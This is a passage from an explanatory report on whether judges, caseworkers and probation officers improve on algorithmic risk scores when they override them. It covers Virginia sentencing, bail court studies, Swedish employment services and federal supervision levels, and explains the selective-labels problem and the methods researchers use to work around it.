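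The state's separate score for sex offenders also had an unexpected effect. Although it could only raise the top of the recommended range, by 50% to 300%, the incarceration rate for rape convictions fell by 5 percentage points after its introduction, and sentences fell by about 24%. Some judges told the researchers that a low score protected them from blame if a person they treated leniently reoffended. This fits Albright's evidence from Kentucky, where lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, apparently because judges faced milder consequences for mistakes.

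#### No clear fall in reoffending

The 2019 paper estimated that the rate of new felony convictions within three years of sentencing rose by about one percentage point, although moving prison places from low-risk to high-risk people should have reduced crime even with the same number of prisoners. The *Online Appendix* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) to the published version gives an estimate of 0.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Measures covering other periods, or counting new charges instead of convictions, also show no clear fall.

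Judges may have learned little from the score. In a random pair of people, one who reoffended and one who did not, the one who reoffended had the higher score 57.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A machine-learning model with more information reached only 59.1%, so the formula was not the main problem. It is hard to predict which people with similar nonviolent convictions will reoffend.

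Judges also had aims other than reducing risk. Being under 30 added 13 points to Virginia's risk score, more than the 9 points for five or more previous incarcerations. But judges often treat youth as a reason for mercy, and defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be diverted than older people with the same score and recommended sentence. This is more plausibly a choice to accept some extra risk than a failure of prediction, because many people think the young are less to blame. *Assessing Risk* describes a common theory of sentencing in which what a person deserves sets the maximum punishment, and risk can matter only below that limit. Reoffending data can therefore test whether the score was accurate, but can't settle whether a sentence was right.

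#### Race, and what full compliance would have done

The score does not use race, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classified as low risk than Black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Previous incarceration, employment, sex and marital status explained most of the difference. Even so, Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities across the state after 2002, though they could not rule out a relative increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences. Among the judges who responded most to the score, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. Part of this increase came from the scores, and judges added to it by treating high-scoring white defendants more leniently than high-scoring Black defendants.

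The later appendix measures such differences in fiscal years 2003 and 2004. With the score, the recommended sentence, the judge and a second risk estimate held constant, discretion led to sentences about 13% longer for Black defendants than for other defendants, and about 23% shorter for people under 23 than for older people.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that if judges had always followed the risk score, there would have been less incarceration overall but longer sentences for young defendants. The size of both effects depends on what counts as following the score, because the recommendation could mean probation or a shorter jail term. Under the four definitions tested in the appendix, average sentences fall by between 12% and 51%, while incarceration falls under three definitions and rises under one.

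After the score was introduced, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. It would have risen by 8 to 16 points if judges had fully followed the score. The effect of full compliance on Black defendants is less consistent, ranging from a 2-point fall in their relative chance of incarceration to a 3-point rise.

Judges came to rely on the score less. Its effect at the cutoff was largest in the first two years and mostly indistinguishable from zero afterwards. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. The novelty may have worn off, or judges may have tried the score and found that it added little to what they already knew.

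## How can anyone tell whether an override was right?

Even in bail decisions, where some judges are allowed to consider only pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests), no one observes the outcomes that would show whether many overrides were right.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm disagree about 160 of 1,000 defendants. The judge releases 100 people whom the algorithm would have detained, and 30 of them commit misconduct. Going by outcomes alone, 70 of these lenient overrides were right and 30 were wrong. The judge also detains 60 people whom the algorithm would have released. A person in jail can't miss court, so nobody learns how many of these harsh overrides were necessary. The judge's total could be anywhere from 70 right overrides out of 160, if none of the 60 would have committed misconduct, to 130, if all of them would have.

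Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as the example. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, and human decisions determine which cases get one. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that money bail adds another filter, because the judge sets an amount and the defendant then pays it or doesn't. Whether an outcome is recorded can therefore depend on the defendant's savings.

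Lenders have the same problem. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a small-loans company as a graduate student. The company could easily check the software where it was stricter than the loan officers, because the officers had made those loans and the company knew who repaid. But if the officers had turned away someone the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Medical researchers call a closely related problem verification bias, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on it back to 1983. Doctors order the definitive test only for some patients, so the accuracy of a cheaper test is known only for those patients.

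### Why released defendants are a misleading sample

The obvious shortcut is to use the people whose outcomes are known. A researcher could take a judge who releases 80% of defendants, find the 80% with the lowest scores, and look at misconduct among those whom the court did release. Angelova and colleagues show what goes wrong. Let M_j be the misconduct rate among the people judge j releases. Let M_s(j) be the algorithmic counterfactual, meaning the misconduct rate if the algorithm had released the same number of people, lowest scores first. Then:

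M_j − observed rate among released low scorers = [M_j − M_s(j)] + [M_s(j) − observed rate among released low scorers]

The first bracket is the answer the researcher wants. The second is selection bias.

Suppose 14% of the people the judge releases commit misconduct. Across the court, judges release seven in eight of the low scorers, and 12% of those commit misconduct. The judge seems to be 2 points worse than the algorithm. But suppose judges detained the other eighth because they had noticed something worrying about them, and 40% of that group would have committed misconduct if released. The true rate for all the low scorers is then 15.5%, so selection bias had lowered the algorithm's apparent rate by 3.5 points, and the judge is actually 1.5 points better.

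If judges instead tend to detain the safer people, the bias goes the other way and the shortcut makes the algorithm look worse than it is. The shortcut gives the right answer only if, among the low scorers, release decisions are unrelated to who would commit misconduct. A researcher who uses it is therefore assuming that judges have no skill at picking out risky people, when that skill is what the researcher set out to measure.

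A common fix is to adjust for everything in the file. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) sets out the condition this requires, known as missing at random, which is that released and detained people with the same recorded characteristics must be equally risky. Researchers can then give extra weight to released people who resemble the detained ones. This method suits overrides poorly because a judge may act on information that isn't in the file. If a judge detains a low scorer because of a threat to a witness, and the threat is a real sign of danger, the condition fails.

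### Contraction: using the most lenient judge

Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. It starts with the most lenient judge, who leaves the fewest outcomes unknown, and uses the algorithm to make that judge's decisions stricter. This requires no guesswork because the outcomes of the people removed are already known. Kleinberg and colleagues used the same idea in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018).

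Two hypothetical judges each handle 1,000 cases, assigned at random so that their defendants are alike. The lenient judge releases 900 people, of whom 144 commit misconduct. The stricter judge releases 800, of whom 112 (14%) do. To compare the algorithm with the stricter judge, the researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 and removes the 100 with the highest risk scores. If 40 of those 100 committed misconduct, then 104 of the remaining 800 (13%) did. The algorithm seems to beat the stricter judge by one percentage point.

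The 13% only approximates the algorithm's own misconduct rate, because the lenient judge had already detained 100 people. Suppose the algorithm would have released 30 of them. The contracted group contains 30 higher-scoring people in their place, 10 of whom committed misconduct. Of the 800 people the algorithm would have released, 770 were actually released, and 94 of those committed misconduct. The other 30 were detained, so anywhere from 0 to 30 of them might have committed misconduct if released. The algorithm's true rate could therefore be anything from 11.8% to 15.5%, which means it may be worse than the stricter judge's.

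Contraction therefore works well when the most lenient judge detains very few people, or detains mostly people the algorithm would detain too. It also needs random assignment, and it can't test an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) addresses cases where all the experts agree. If every judge, even the most lenient, detains people accused of a certain kind of threat, nobody can observe what those people would have done if released. The paper proposes treating such unanimous decisions as if they were known outcomes when there is reason to think the agreement comes from expertise. That may be sensible for training an algorithm, but it can't show whether the judges are right.

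### Extrapolation: extending the trend across judges

Angelova and colleagues also compare randomly assigned judges, but they use all of them to project the misconduct rate if the algorithm released everyone below a given score. That rate would be the average risk of everyone below the score. With random assignment, this average is the same for every judge, so data from judges with different release rates can all help to estimate it.

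Suppose that among defendants below some cutoff, one judge releases 70%, and 12% of those released commit misconduct. A second judge releases 80%, of whom 14% commit misconduct, and a third releases 90%, of whom 16% do. A straight line through these points reaches 18% at full release.

| Share released below the cutoff | Misconduct rate among those released | Misconduct cases per 1,000 defendants | Added by the last 100 released |
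|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 84 | |
| 80% | 14% | 112 | 28 |
| 90% | 16% | 144 | 32 |
| 100% (projected) | 18% | 180 | 36 |

Nobody observed the final 100 people. The last column is based on the assumption that the rise from 28 to 32 would continue, so that 36 of them would have committed misconduct.

Suppose that 80% of defendants fall below this cutoff. If an algorithm released exactly those people, 18% of them would commit misconduct. If a judge also releases 80% of defendants but 20% of those released commit misconduct, the judge does two percentage points worse. Per 1,000 defendants, that is 160 cases of misconduct instead of 144. Since the release rate is the same, the judge's preference for leniency or severity can't explain the gap.

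In practice the judges' points scatter around the line. Angelova and colleagues study 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city. In the September 2023 version of their paper, they estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if everyone were released, with a standard error of one percentage point. For defendants whom the algorithm recommended for release, the estimate is 13.8%. A more flexible line lowers these estimates by about a point, to 13.5% and 12.8%. They repeat the estimation for cutoffs that would release from just under 70% to 100% of defendants, so that they can compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate.

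The method assumes that judges receive similar cases. The city's court runs day and night with judges on a rota, so the paper adjusts for the shift and the time. It finds no sign that particular judges get particular kinds of defendants. The method also assumes that the trend continues beyond the observed range. This extrapolation is short at the lower scores, where at least one judge usually released everybody.

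Many studies that compare judges need them to be equally good at their job, but Angelova and colleagues' study does not. These studies usually assume that a judge who is harsher overall is harsher towards every kind of person. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026) shows how that assumption can fail, using three invented judges who decide whether people are liable for negligence. The one who finds liability most often, in 59% of cases, wrongly blames 5% of the careful people. The one who finds it least often, in 51% of cases, wrongly blames 45% of them. A study that treated the first judge as simply a stricter version of the second could misjudge how a liability finding affects people. Angelova and colleagues need to assume only that the average relationship between release and misconduct holds, so judges in their study can be strict either because they are perceptive or because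 they aren't.

### Bounds: how much follows without the trend

If we assume nothing about the final 100 people in the table, anywhere from 0 to 100 of them might have committed misconduct, so the rate at full release is between 14.4% and 24.4%. The judge with a 20% rate could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 points worse than the algorithm to 4.4 points better.

Real data can be even less informative. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct, and then that every one of them would, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%. But these bounds ignore random assignment. When the researchers extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff, and applied the two extreme assumptions only to the few remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm, close to the 90%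 in their main estimate. The main result therefore depends much more on random assignment, and on the existence of very lenient judges, than on extrapolating beyond those judges.

Researchers can make weaker assumptions than those needed to draw a line. Liu and colleagues describe work by Rambachan and others (2025) that produces bounds under various restrictions on how people were selected, and anyone who disagrees with a result can say which restriction they reject. In the example, a researcher might assume that the final 100 are at least as risky as the people released, whose misconduct rate is 16%, but no more than three times as risky. Then 16 to 48 of them would commit misconduct, and the rate at full release would be between 16% and 19.2%. Under these assumptions, the judge with 20% is worse than the algorithm by 0.8 to 4 points.

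Liu and colleagues show that researchers can sometimes rank two algorithms without knowing how accurate either is. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions, and fairness by how close two groups' rates of favourable decisions are. For some existing algorithms, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their October 2026 draft is preliminary, and they have not yet applied the method to real data.

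Another response is to collect some of the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) deals with tail risk, the average loss in the worst cases, and calculates which missing outcomes would reduce uncertainty the most relative to the cost of collecting them. A lender could collect some by approving a few applicants it would normally reject. A court would find it harder to justify releasing people it thinks are dangerous in order to collect data.

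When researchers cannot collect outcomes, they sometimes ask experts to guess them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients have a recorded recovery outcome. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and expert guesses for the rest. This is better than dropping the uncertain patients, but it would be a weak test of overrides because it would check one expert's judgement against another's.

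### Showing the score at random

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses an experiment to avoid much of this trouble. The judge decides every case, but chance determines whether the judge sees the algorithm's score and recommendation. The researchers count two kinds of error: releasing someone who commits misconduct, and imposing a harsher condition on someone who would not have committed any if released. They tested the method in Dane County, where the harsher condition was cash bail, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with detention.

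Suppose each arm of the experiment has 1,000 cases. Without the score, judges release 700 people, of whom 140 commit misconduct and 560 do not. With it, they release 740, of whom 148 commit misconduct and 592 do not. Wrong releases therefore rise by 8. Wrong detentions cannot be observed, because nobody knows which detained people would have avoided misconduct if released.

Let N be the number of people in each arm who would not commit misconduct if released. N is unknown, but chance decided who went into which arm, so it is the same in both apart from sampling error. Everyone in this group is either correctly released or wrongly detained. Without the score, the number of wrong detentions is therefore N − 560. With the score, it is N − 592. Subtracting one from the other gives:

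(N − 592) − (N − 560) = −32

The unknown N cancels when the two arms are compared. Per 1,000 cases, showing the score prevented 32 wrong detentions and added 8 wrong releases, a net reduction of 24 errors. Misclassification therefore fell by 2.4 percentage points, even though neither arm's error rate is known.

| If N is | Errors without the score | Errors with the score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
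| 600 | 180 | 156 | 24 |
| 700 | 280 | 256 | 24 |
| 800 | 380 | 356 | 24 |

The figure of 24 assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If a wrong detention counts for a fraction *ℓ* of a wrong release, the change in total harm is 8 − 32*ℓ*, which is −24 at *ℓ* = 1 and zero at *ℓ* = 0.25. Someone who thinks a wrong release is more than four times as bad as a wrong detention would therefore conclude that showing the score increased total harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues turn this into a test that gives the range of weights for which the data favour one arm or the other.

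In the example, the misconduct rate among released people is 20% in both arms, but judges release 40 more people when they see the score, and 32 of those 40 commit no misconduct. When the two errors count equally, releasing more people reduces misclassification as long as fewer than half of the extra people commit misconduct. D'Amour shows this connection by rewriting the result in terms of two figures that institutions already track, the share of cases accepted and the share of all cases that are accepted and go wrong. Misclassification may fall because judges change their cutoff, rank people more accurately, or both. Angelova and colleagues hold the release rate fixed to separate the two, so their method and this experiment can give different results for the same judge without either being wrong.

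The experiment has three requirements. Every case must have some chance of being assigned to either arm. The score must affect the defendant only through the judge's decision, so this requirement fails if judges tell defendants their scores and that changes how they behave. And seeing the score in one case must not change how the judge decides the next case without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues limit their analysis to first arrests to make this last requirement more plausible. They also leave aside other conditions of release, such as monitoring and drug testing. If seeing the score led judges to add monitoring to some releases, misconduct could fall without any change in the decisions the study counts.

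#### From advice to overrides

This design tests whether showing the score helps. Testing the overrides requires a comparison with an algorithm that decides alone, and the experiment has no such arm. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore only put bounds on the difference between the judges and the algorithm. D'Amour shows that, with a single group of judges, the width of the bounds depends only on the share of people whom the judges detained and the algorithm would have released. With equal weights, the width is twice that share. The judge in the opening example made 60 harsh overrides in 1,000 cases, so the bounds are 12 points wide, from 2 points worse than the algorithm to 10 points better. The 100 lenient overrides add no uncertainty, because their outcomes are known.

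Combining two arms can narrow the bounds further. Suppose the algorithm would release 800 people in each arm. Without the score, judges release 700 of them; 600 behave well and 100 commit misconduct. With the score, judges release 720; 590 behave well and 130 commit misconduct. Because the two groups of 800 are alike, each must contain at least the 600 people who behave well in the first arm and the 130 who commit misconduct in the second. That leaves 70 people in doubt, compared with 100 using the first arm alone or 80 using the second. D'Amour notes that this improves on the approach of Lakkaraju and colleagues, which relies on the single most lenient source of decisions.

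### What the outcome leaves out

None of these methods can show whether a single override was right. If a judge releases someone with a 10% risk of misconduct and that person misses court, the judge may still have been right, since this happens with one in ten such people. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that an outcome depends partly on luck, and that a score based on outcomes also leaves out what the decision-maker believed and wanted. Luck averages out only over many cases. For a judge with 100 releases and a misconduct rate of 15%, the standard error is about 3.6 percentage points, too large to detect a two-point gap. Reducing it to one point takes about 1,275 releases.

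Collecting more cases doesn't help if the decision-maker had an aim that the data don't measure. Suppose the algorithm would release 800 people with 112 cases of misconduct, and a judge releases 800 with 128. The 16 extra cases could be the result of bad prediction, or the judge may have knowingly released some riskier parents to keep their children out of care. The data would include the extra misconduct but not the benefit to the children. Kleinberg and colleagues call such missing aims omitted payoffs. They are a problem for every method above, including the randomised experiment, because someone must decide beforehand which outcomes count.

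The outcome used to judge a decision can be narrow. Rambachan's research on bail looks only at whether released people turn up for their next court date, according to Courthouse News' *can algorithms help judges make decisions*. In the same article, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil argues that when to jail people before trial is a philosophical and political question. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, which is that their measure counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would miss court if released without it. Some of those people would miss court even with cash bail, so imposing it would achieve nothing. Distinguishing them from the people whom cash bail would deter requires stronger assumptions than the experiment provides.

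In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law requires judges to consider only misconduct. A judge who secretly pursues other aims fails in that duty but might still predict misconduct well. The researchers therefore repeat the analysis for missed court dates alone, new arrests alone and violent arrests alone, in case judges care about only one of these. They also weight each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, which barely changes the result.

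Their most useful check compares judges with the algorithm within groups, such as younger defendants or people facing less serious charges. A judge who is lenient with young defendants, but can tell which of them are risky, should do as well as the algorithm within that group. In every group they examined, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm, so a simple preference for one of those groups is an unlikely explanation. The check doesn't rule out aims that apply across groups. A judge who released people so they could keep their jobs would still look like a poor forecaster.

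## Do judges and caseworkers improve on the algorithm when they override it?

Studies using the extrapolation method found that most judges in a mid-Atlantic city's bail court and most caseworkers in Sweden's public employment service did not improve on the algorithm when they overrode it. A minority in both places did better than the algorithm. In Sweden, many overrides had little to do with prediction.

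### Bail judges

The 62 bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied overrode the algorithm's recommendation in 18% of 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, meaning they missed court or were arrested again before trial. The researchers estimate that the algorithm could have released just as many people with a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points lower. The judges released about 830 of every 1,000 defendants, and about 132 of those released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 112 under the algorithm.

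An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have at the same release rate, and 10% did better. The standard error is 6 percentage points, so the share doing worse is probably at least 78%. Angelova and colleagues report the same shares in the version the *Review of Economic Studies* published in 2025. The more detailed figures here come from the September 2023 working paper.

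The working paper also estimates that 69% of judges did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. The lottery's misconduct rate would equal the average risk of all defendants, which the researchers estimate at 14.7%. If that is right, the judges were detaining the safer people, and only about 9% of those they detained would have committed misconduct if released. But if the true average were 15.9%, slightly more than one standard error higher, the judges as a group would have matched the lottery. The 69% estimate has a standard error of 14 points. The evidence that most judges did worse than the algorithm is much stronger than the evidence that most did worse than the lottery.

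Other checks support the result. A machine-learning algorithm using the same inputs would have lowered misconduct by a further 0.4 points, and 95% of judges did worse than it. Under a different correction for sampling error, an estimated 92% of judges did worse than the city's own algorithm. Luck doesn't explain the differences between judges. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and used the earlier half to predict the gap between the judge's misconduct rate and the algorithm's in the later half. For each additional point in the predicted gap, the actual gap was 0.69 points larger on average.

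However, these judges had little chance to learn about a defendant. They generally made their decisions before the hearing, from a written report, and the hearing took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. Their overrides therefore mostly show how well they interpreted a report. Judges who question defendants at length might do better or worse.

### What the better judges did differently

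The researchers put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, a generous standard that would include a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse. On average, this group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above it.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores and for similar defendants. The researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the algorithm's own inputs. If the judges had always done what the model predicted, both groups would have had nearly the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's. The better judges' actual rate was lower than predicted, and the weaker judges' was higher. This suggests that the groups differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm didn't have.

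Some of that information was in the report. Weaker judges were less willing than better ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people with aggravating factors that did predict misconduct, such as a perceived threat to a victim. But predictable habits like these, including how judges used facts in the report, explain only about 1.0 of the weaker group's 3.5 points. The researchers attribute much of the rest to inconsistency.

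For example, after judges heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while better judges' rate barely changed. Such a case is almost no evidence about the next defendant. Each estimate has a standard error of 2.2 points, so the evidence that the two groups differ is only suggestive.

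Weaker judges also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score, although the report did not show what a defendant could afford. A judge who guesses that amount wrong may keep a low-risk person in jail or let a high-risk person buy release. The better judges more often ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment. If those conditions prevent misconduct, part of the better judges' advantage comes from what they ordered rather than whom they released.

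The researchers also surveyed 28 of the judges about how they decide whether to set money bail. The better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

A judge's background was much less informative. Experience, sex, race, political affiliation, having a law degree and having worked as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, with a standard error of 12 points. This difference may be due to chance, because the researchers tested eight characteristics. Even if none mattered, the probability that at least one would look statistically significant would be about one in three.

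### Caseworkers in Sweden

*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) applies the same method to 130,705 decisions made by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service in 2022. The service's algorithm predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months without help, and recommends either independent search or a programme such as coaching or training. Jobseekers book a remote meeting without knowing which caseworker they will get, so assignment is close to random.

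Swedish caseworkers overrode 13.5% of recommendations on average, including 9.3% of those for independent search and 53.7% of those for a programme. The bail judges showed a similar pattern, overriding 12% of recommendations for release and 54% of those for detention. The Swedish figures are less exact because the records do not directly show what each caseworker decided. Rambjer infers some decisions from whether the person started a programme within three months, so a delayed start could count as an override.

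Caseworkers had some reason to doubt the algorithm. It classified 68% of outcomes correctly, compared with 57% for random classification. It relied heavily on statistics about jobseekers' postcode areas, and its training data missed many people who had found work or started studying. The service updated it in April 2023, so these results apply to an earlier version.

#### Need and benefit

A bail judge who detains the riskiest people also prevents the most misconduct, because people in jail can't miss court. But in a job centre, the person most likely to stay unemployed may not be the one a programme would help most. Rambjer therefore distinguishes a needs-based allocation, which gives places to those least likely to find work without help, from an efficient one, which gives places to those whose chances would improve most.

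Suppose Anna has a 20% chance of finding work alone and 25% with a programme, while Erik has 50% alone and 65% with it. Anna needs the place more, but Erik would benefit more. Rambjer's model combines the two aims as follows:

value of a place = α(1 − y) + (1 − α)γ

Here *y* is the chance of finding work without the programme, γ is how much the programme raises that chance, and α is the weight on need. Giving Anna a place is worth more than giving Erik one whenever α is above 0.25. The algorithm estimates only *y*, so even if its estimates were perfect, it would sometimes give the wrong person a place if benefit also matters. Caseworkers could therefore improve on it.

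On average they did not take it. Rambjer measures how well places match need by looking at the people left to search alone. For a given number of them, a higher employment rate means that the places went to people who needed them more. The algorithm's rate was 1.8 points above random assignment and the caseworkers' was 0.5 points above it, so overrides lost 1.3 of the 1.8 points. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm, although 71% beat random assignment. (One sentence in the paper puts caseworkers 0.5 points below random, but its table and its other figures put them above.)

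The service had already made its algorithm less effective by adjusting the cutoffs to favour people who had been unemployed longer. Without that adjustment, using the score would have outperformed random assignment by 2.8 points. The adjustment therefore reduced the gain by about a point, nearly as much as the overrides did.

Overrides did not raise total employment either. Rambjer compared jobseekers who happened to get caseworkers with different override rates. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered full-time employment within six months by about 1.4 percentage points. Within twelve months, the estimated fall was smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although earnings were still about 3% lower. Training can take more than a year to help jobseekers, so these results are weak evidence about its eventual benefits.

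#### Reasons for overriding

Caseworkers had to record a reason when they overrode a recommendation for job search assistance, a programme of coaching and help with applications. The table shows how people fared when a caseworker let them search alone instead. For comparison, random assignment would have given an employment rate of 55.6%.

| Recorded reason | People | Employment within six months, relative to random assignment |
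|---|---|---|
| Already working or about to start a job | 1,164 | +23.5 points |
| Caseworker thought the person likely to find work | 502 | +6.8 points |
| Already receiving help from a transition organisation | 295 | −16.5 points |
| On a company's board, so ineligible | 448 | −17.5 points |
| Declined the programme | 195 | −32.0 points |

Caseworkers did better than chance when they said they were predicting that someone would find work. The lower rows reflect eligibility rules, help from elsewhere and refusals. A caseworker who correctly applies the rule about company boards will score badly on the needs measure, because people excluded under it often stay unemployed.

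Rambjer concludes that poor prediction alone is unlikely to explain the caseworkers' results. This is plausible, but the comparison is rough because the benchmark covers all jobseekers, whereas the service recommended job search assistance only to people who had been unemployed for at least 180 or 250 days, depending on the date. Caseworkers also did not have to record reasons for the roughly 11,000 overrides in which they gave a programme to someone the algorithm would have left to search alone.

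#### Natives and immigrants

The overrides shifted programme places towards people born in Sweden. The algorithm recommended a programme for 6.6% of natives and 16.1% of immigrants, while caseworkers assigned one to 12.7% of natives and 15.3% of immigrants. Rambjer considers the algorithm biased against natives because the gap in its recommendations is much larger than the gap in the two groups' average chances of finding work.

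That depends on how bias is defined. Programmes were meant for the people with the worst prospects, and two groups with similar averages can have very different numbers of people below a low cutoff. Suppose everyone in one group has a 50% chance of finding work, while in the other, 80% have a 60% chance and 20% have a 10% chance. Both groups average 50%, but an accurate algorithm with a cutoff of 20% would recommend programmes only to people in the second group.

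More overrides were associated with lower six-month employment among natives, by about 1.6 points at the average override rate. The estimate for immigrants is a fall of 0.9 points, but it is too imprecise to distinguish from zero or from the effect on natives. The data therefore do not show that the fall in employment was limited to natives.

### Supervision levels in probation and parole

Probation and parole officers override recommendations about how closely to supervise people in the community. US federal officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which scores each person from 0 to 18 and assigns one of four risk levels. *Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) studied 259,571 people whom officers assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk level in 10.6% of cases, and about 99% of these overrides raised it.

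The levels officers assigned predicted rearrest less well than the original ones. Among people whose level was overridden, the original level ranked someone who was rearrested within two years above someone who wasn't 67% of the time, counting ties as half. The level after the override did so 56% of the time. Officers moved 62% of these people to the highest level, but only 16.9% of those moved there were rearrested, the same rate as among people placed one level below.

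A policy on sex offences caused much of this loss. It accounted for 45% of overrides and put 93% of the people affected at the highest level, whatever their score. Because nearly everyone in this group was at the same level, the levels no longer showed who was more likely to be arrested again, and accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. For discretionary overrides, which depended more on an officer's view of the individual, accuracy fell only from 67% to 63%. The study counted arrests for any new offence, so it does not show whether officers were right to worry about rare but very serious crimes.

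Earlier studies reviewed by Cohen and colleagues mostly agree, although override rates vary widely. Wormith and others (2012) found that Canadian officers overrode 35% of risk levels for people convicted of sex crimes and 15% for others, and that overrides reduced accuracy. In another Canadian sample, Guay and Parent (2018) found overrides in 6.5% of cases, most of them lenient, but accuracy still fell among the people affected. McCafferty (2015) found a 7% override rate for young people in Ohio, with no statistically significant loss of accuracy.

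#### When supervision changes the outcome

Researchers can observe arrests at every supervision level, so these studies avoid the missing outcomes that complicate bail research. But supervision may prevent crime. If an officer correctly identifies someone as dangerous and closer supervision prevents a new offence, the override will look like a mistake.

Cohen and colleagues doubt this explanation because the people with overrides had the same overall rearrest rate, 15.0%, under the original and the adjusted levels. But both rates cover the same people and the same arrests, so they have to match whether or not supervision works.

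Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, try to measure the effect of supervision directly. They studied 8,352 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cutoff between supervision levels. Officers made 1,254 harsh and 941 lenient overrides, a combined rate of 26%. Harsh overrides were associated with a rearrest rate 5 to 8 percentage points lower over three years, and lenient ones with no clear change. If supervision caused this difference, the harsh overrides prevented crime and the lenient ones saved officers' time without measurably increasing rearrests.

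But officers chose which recommendations to override. The parolees they chose to supervise more closely had more past convictions for violence, but they were also older and had fewer arrests for drug and property offences, so they may have been less likely to be arrested again even without closer supervision. Assamidanov and Powell emphasise that parolees were assigned to officers at random, but their main estimates compare parolees for whom officers overrode the recommendation with parolees for whom they followed it. Random assignment to officers doesn't make those two groups alike.

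### Would binding recommendations be better?

If overrides make decisions less accurate on average, an institution could forbid them. The case for forbidding them is strongest in the bail court, where the law allows only one aim and the algorithm outperformed nine in ten judges. If the judges had kept their release rates but strictly followed the algorithm's ranking, the misconduct rate would have fallen by an estimated 2.4 percentage points.

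Ending all overrides would also have lost whatever the better judges added. On average, the better group did 1.5 points better than the algorithm and the other group did 3.5 points worse. These averages match the overall result of 2.4 points worse if the better group handled about 22% of cases. Letting only that group override would then have lowered misconduct by about 2.7 points, compared with 2.4 if no judge could override. The extra 0.3 points may be an overestimate, because the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges into groups and to compare them.

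A court would also struggle to identify the better judges. The average judge in the study released about 500 people in three and a half years, so the standard error of that judge's misconduct rate is about 1.6 points, which is larger than the better group's average advantage. At that pace, reducing the standard error to one point would take about nine years. Angelova and colleagues say their estimates are generally too imprecise to assess individual judges reliably.

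They suggest two ways to use the better judges' skill without identifying every good judge. Courts could teach other judges which private information to consider, such as a defendant's finances when setting money bail. Designers could add that information to the algorithm. Nobody has yet shown that either would work in this court, and facts that helped a skilled judge may be hard to record consistently.

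Binding recommendations make less sense where decision-makers have several legitimate aims. In Sweden, they would have sent people about to start a job to job-search coaching. The employment service could prevent that by exempting people with a job offer, while still restricting other overrides.

In federal supervision, the largest loss of accuracy came from treating a whole category of people as high risk. Cohen and colleagues report that officers had recently lost the power to move people convicted of sex offences to the highest risk level regardless of their score. Such a change can make the risk levels more accurate while still letting officers override in individual cases.

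## Do child welfare screeners correct the algorithm's errors?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used an algorithm to score reports of child neglect since August 2016. In the early years, a software fault showed staff many wrong scores, which let researchers see whether they would follow them. Staff often made the decision that the correct score would have supported. It is less clear whether staff improve on the algorithm when it works properly, and researchers disagree about the algorithm's effect on racial gaps.

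### From a phone call to a score

State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse. Hotline staff have discretion over other reports, most of which allege neglect. A screener takes the call, checks the family's records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

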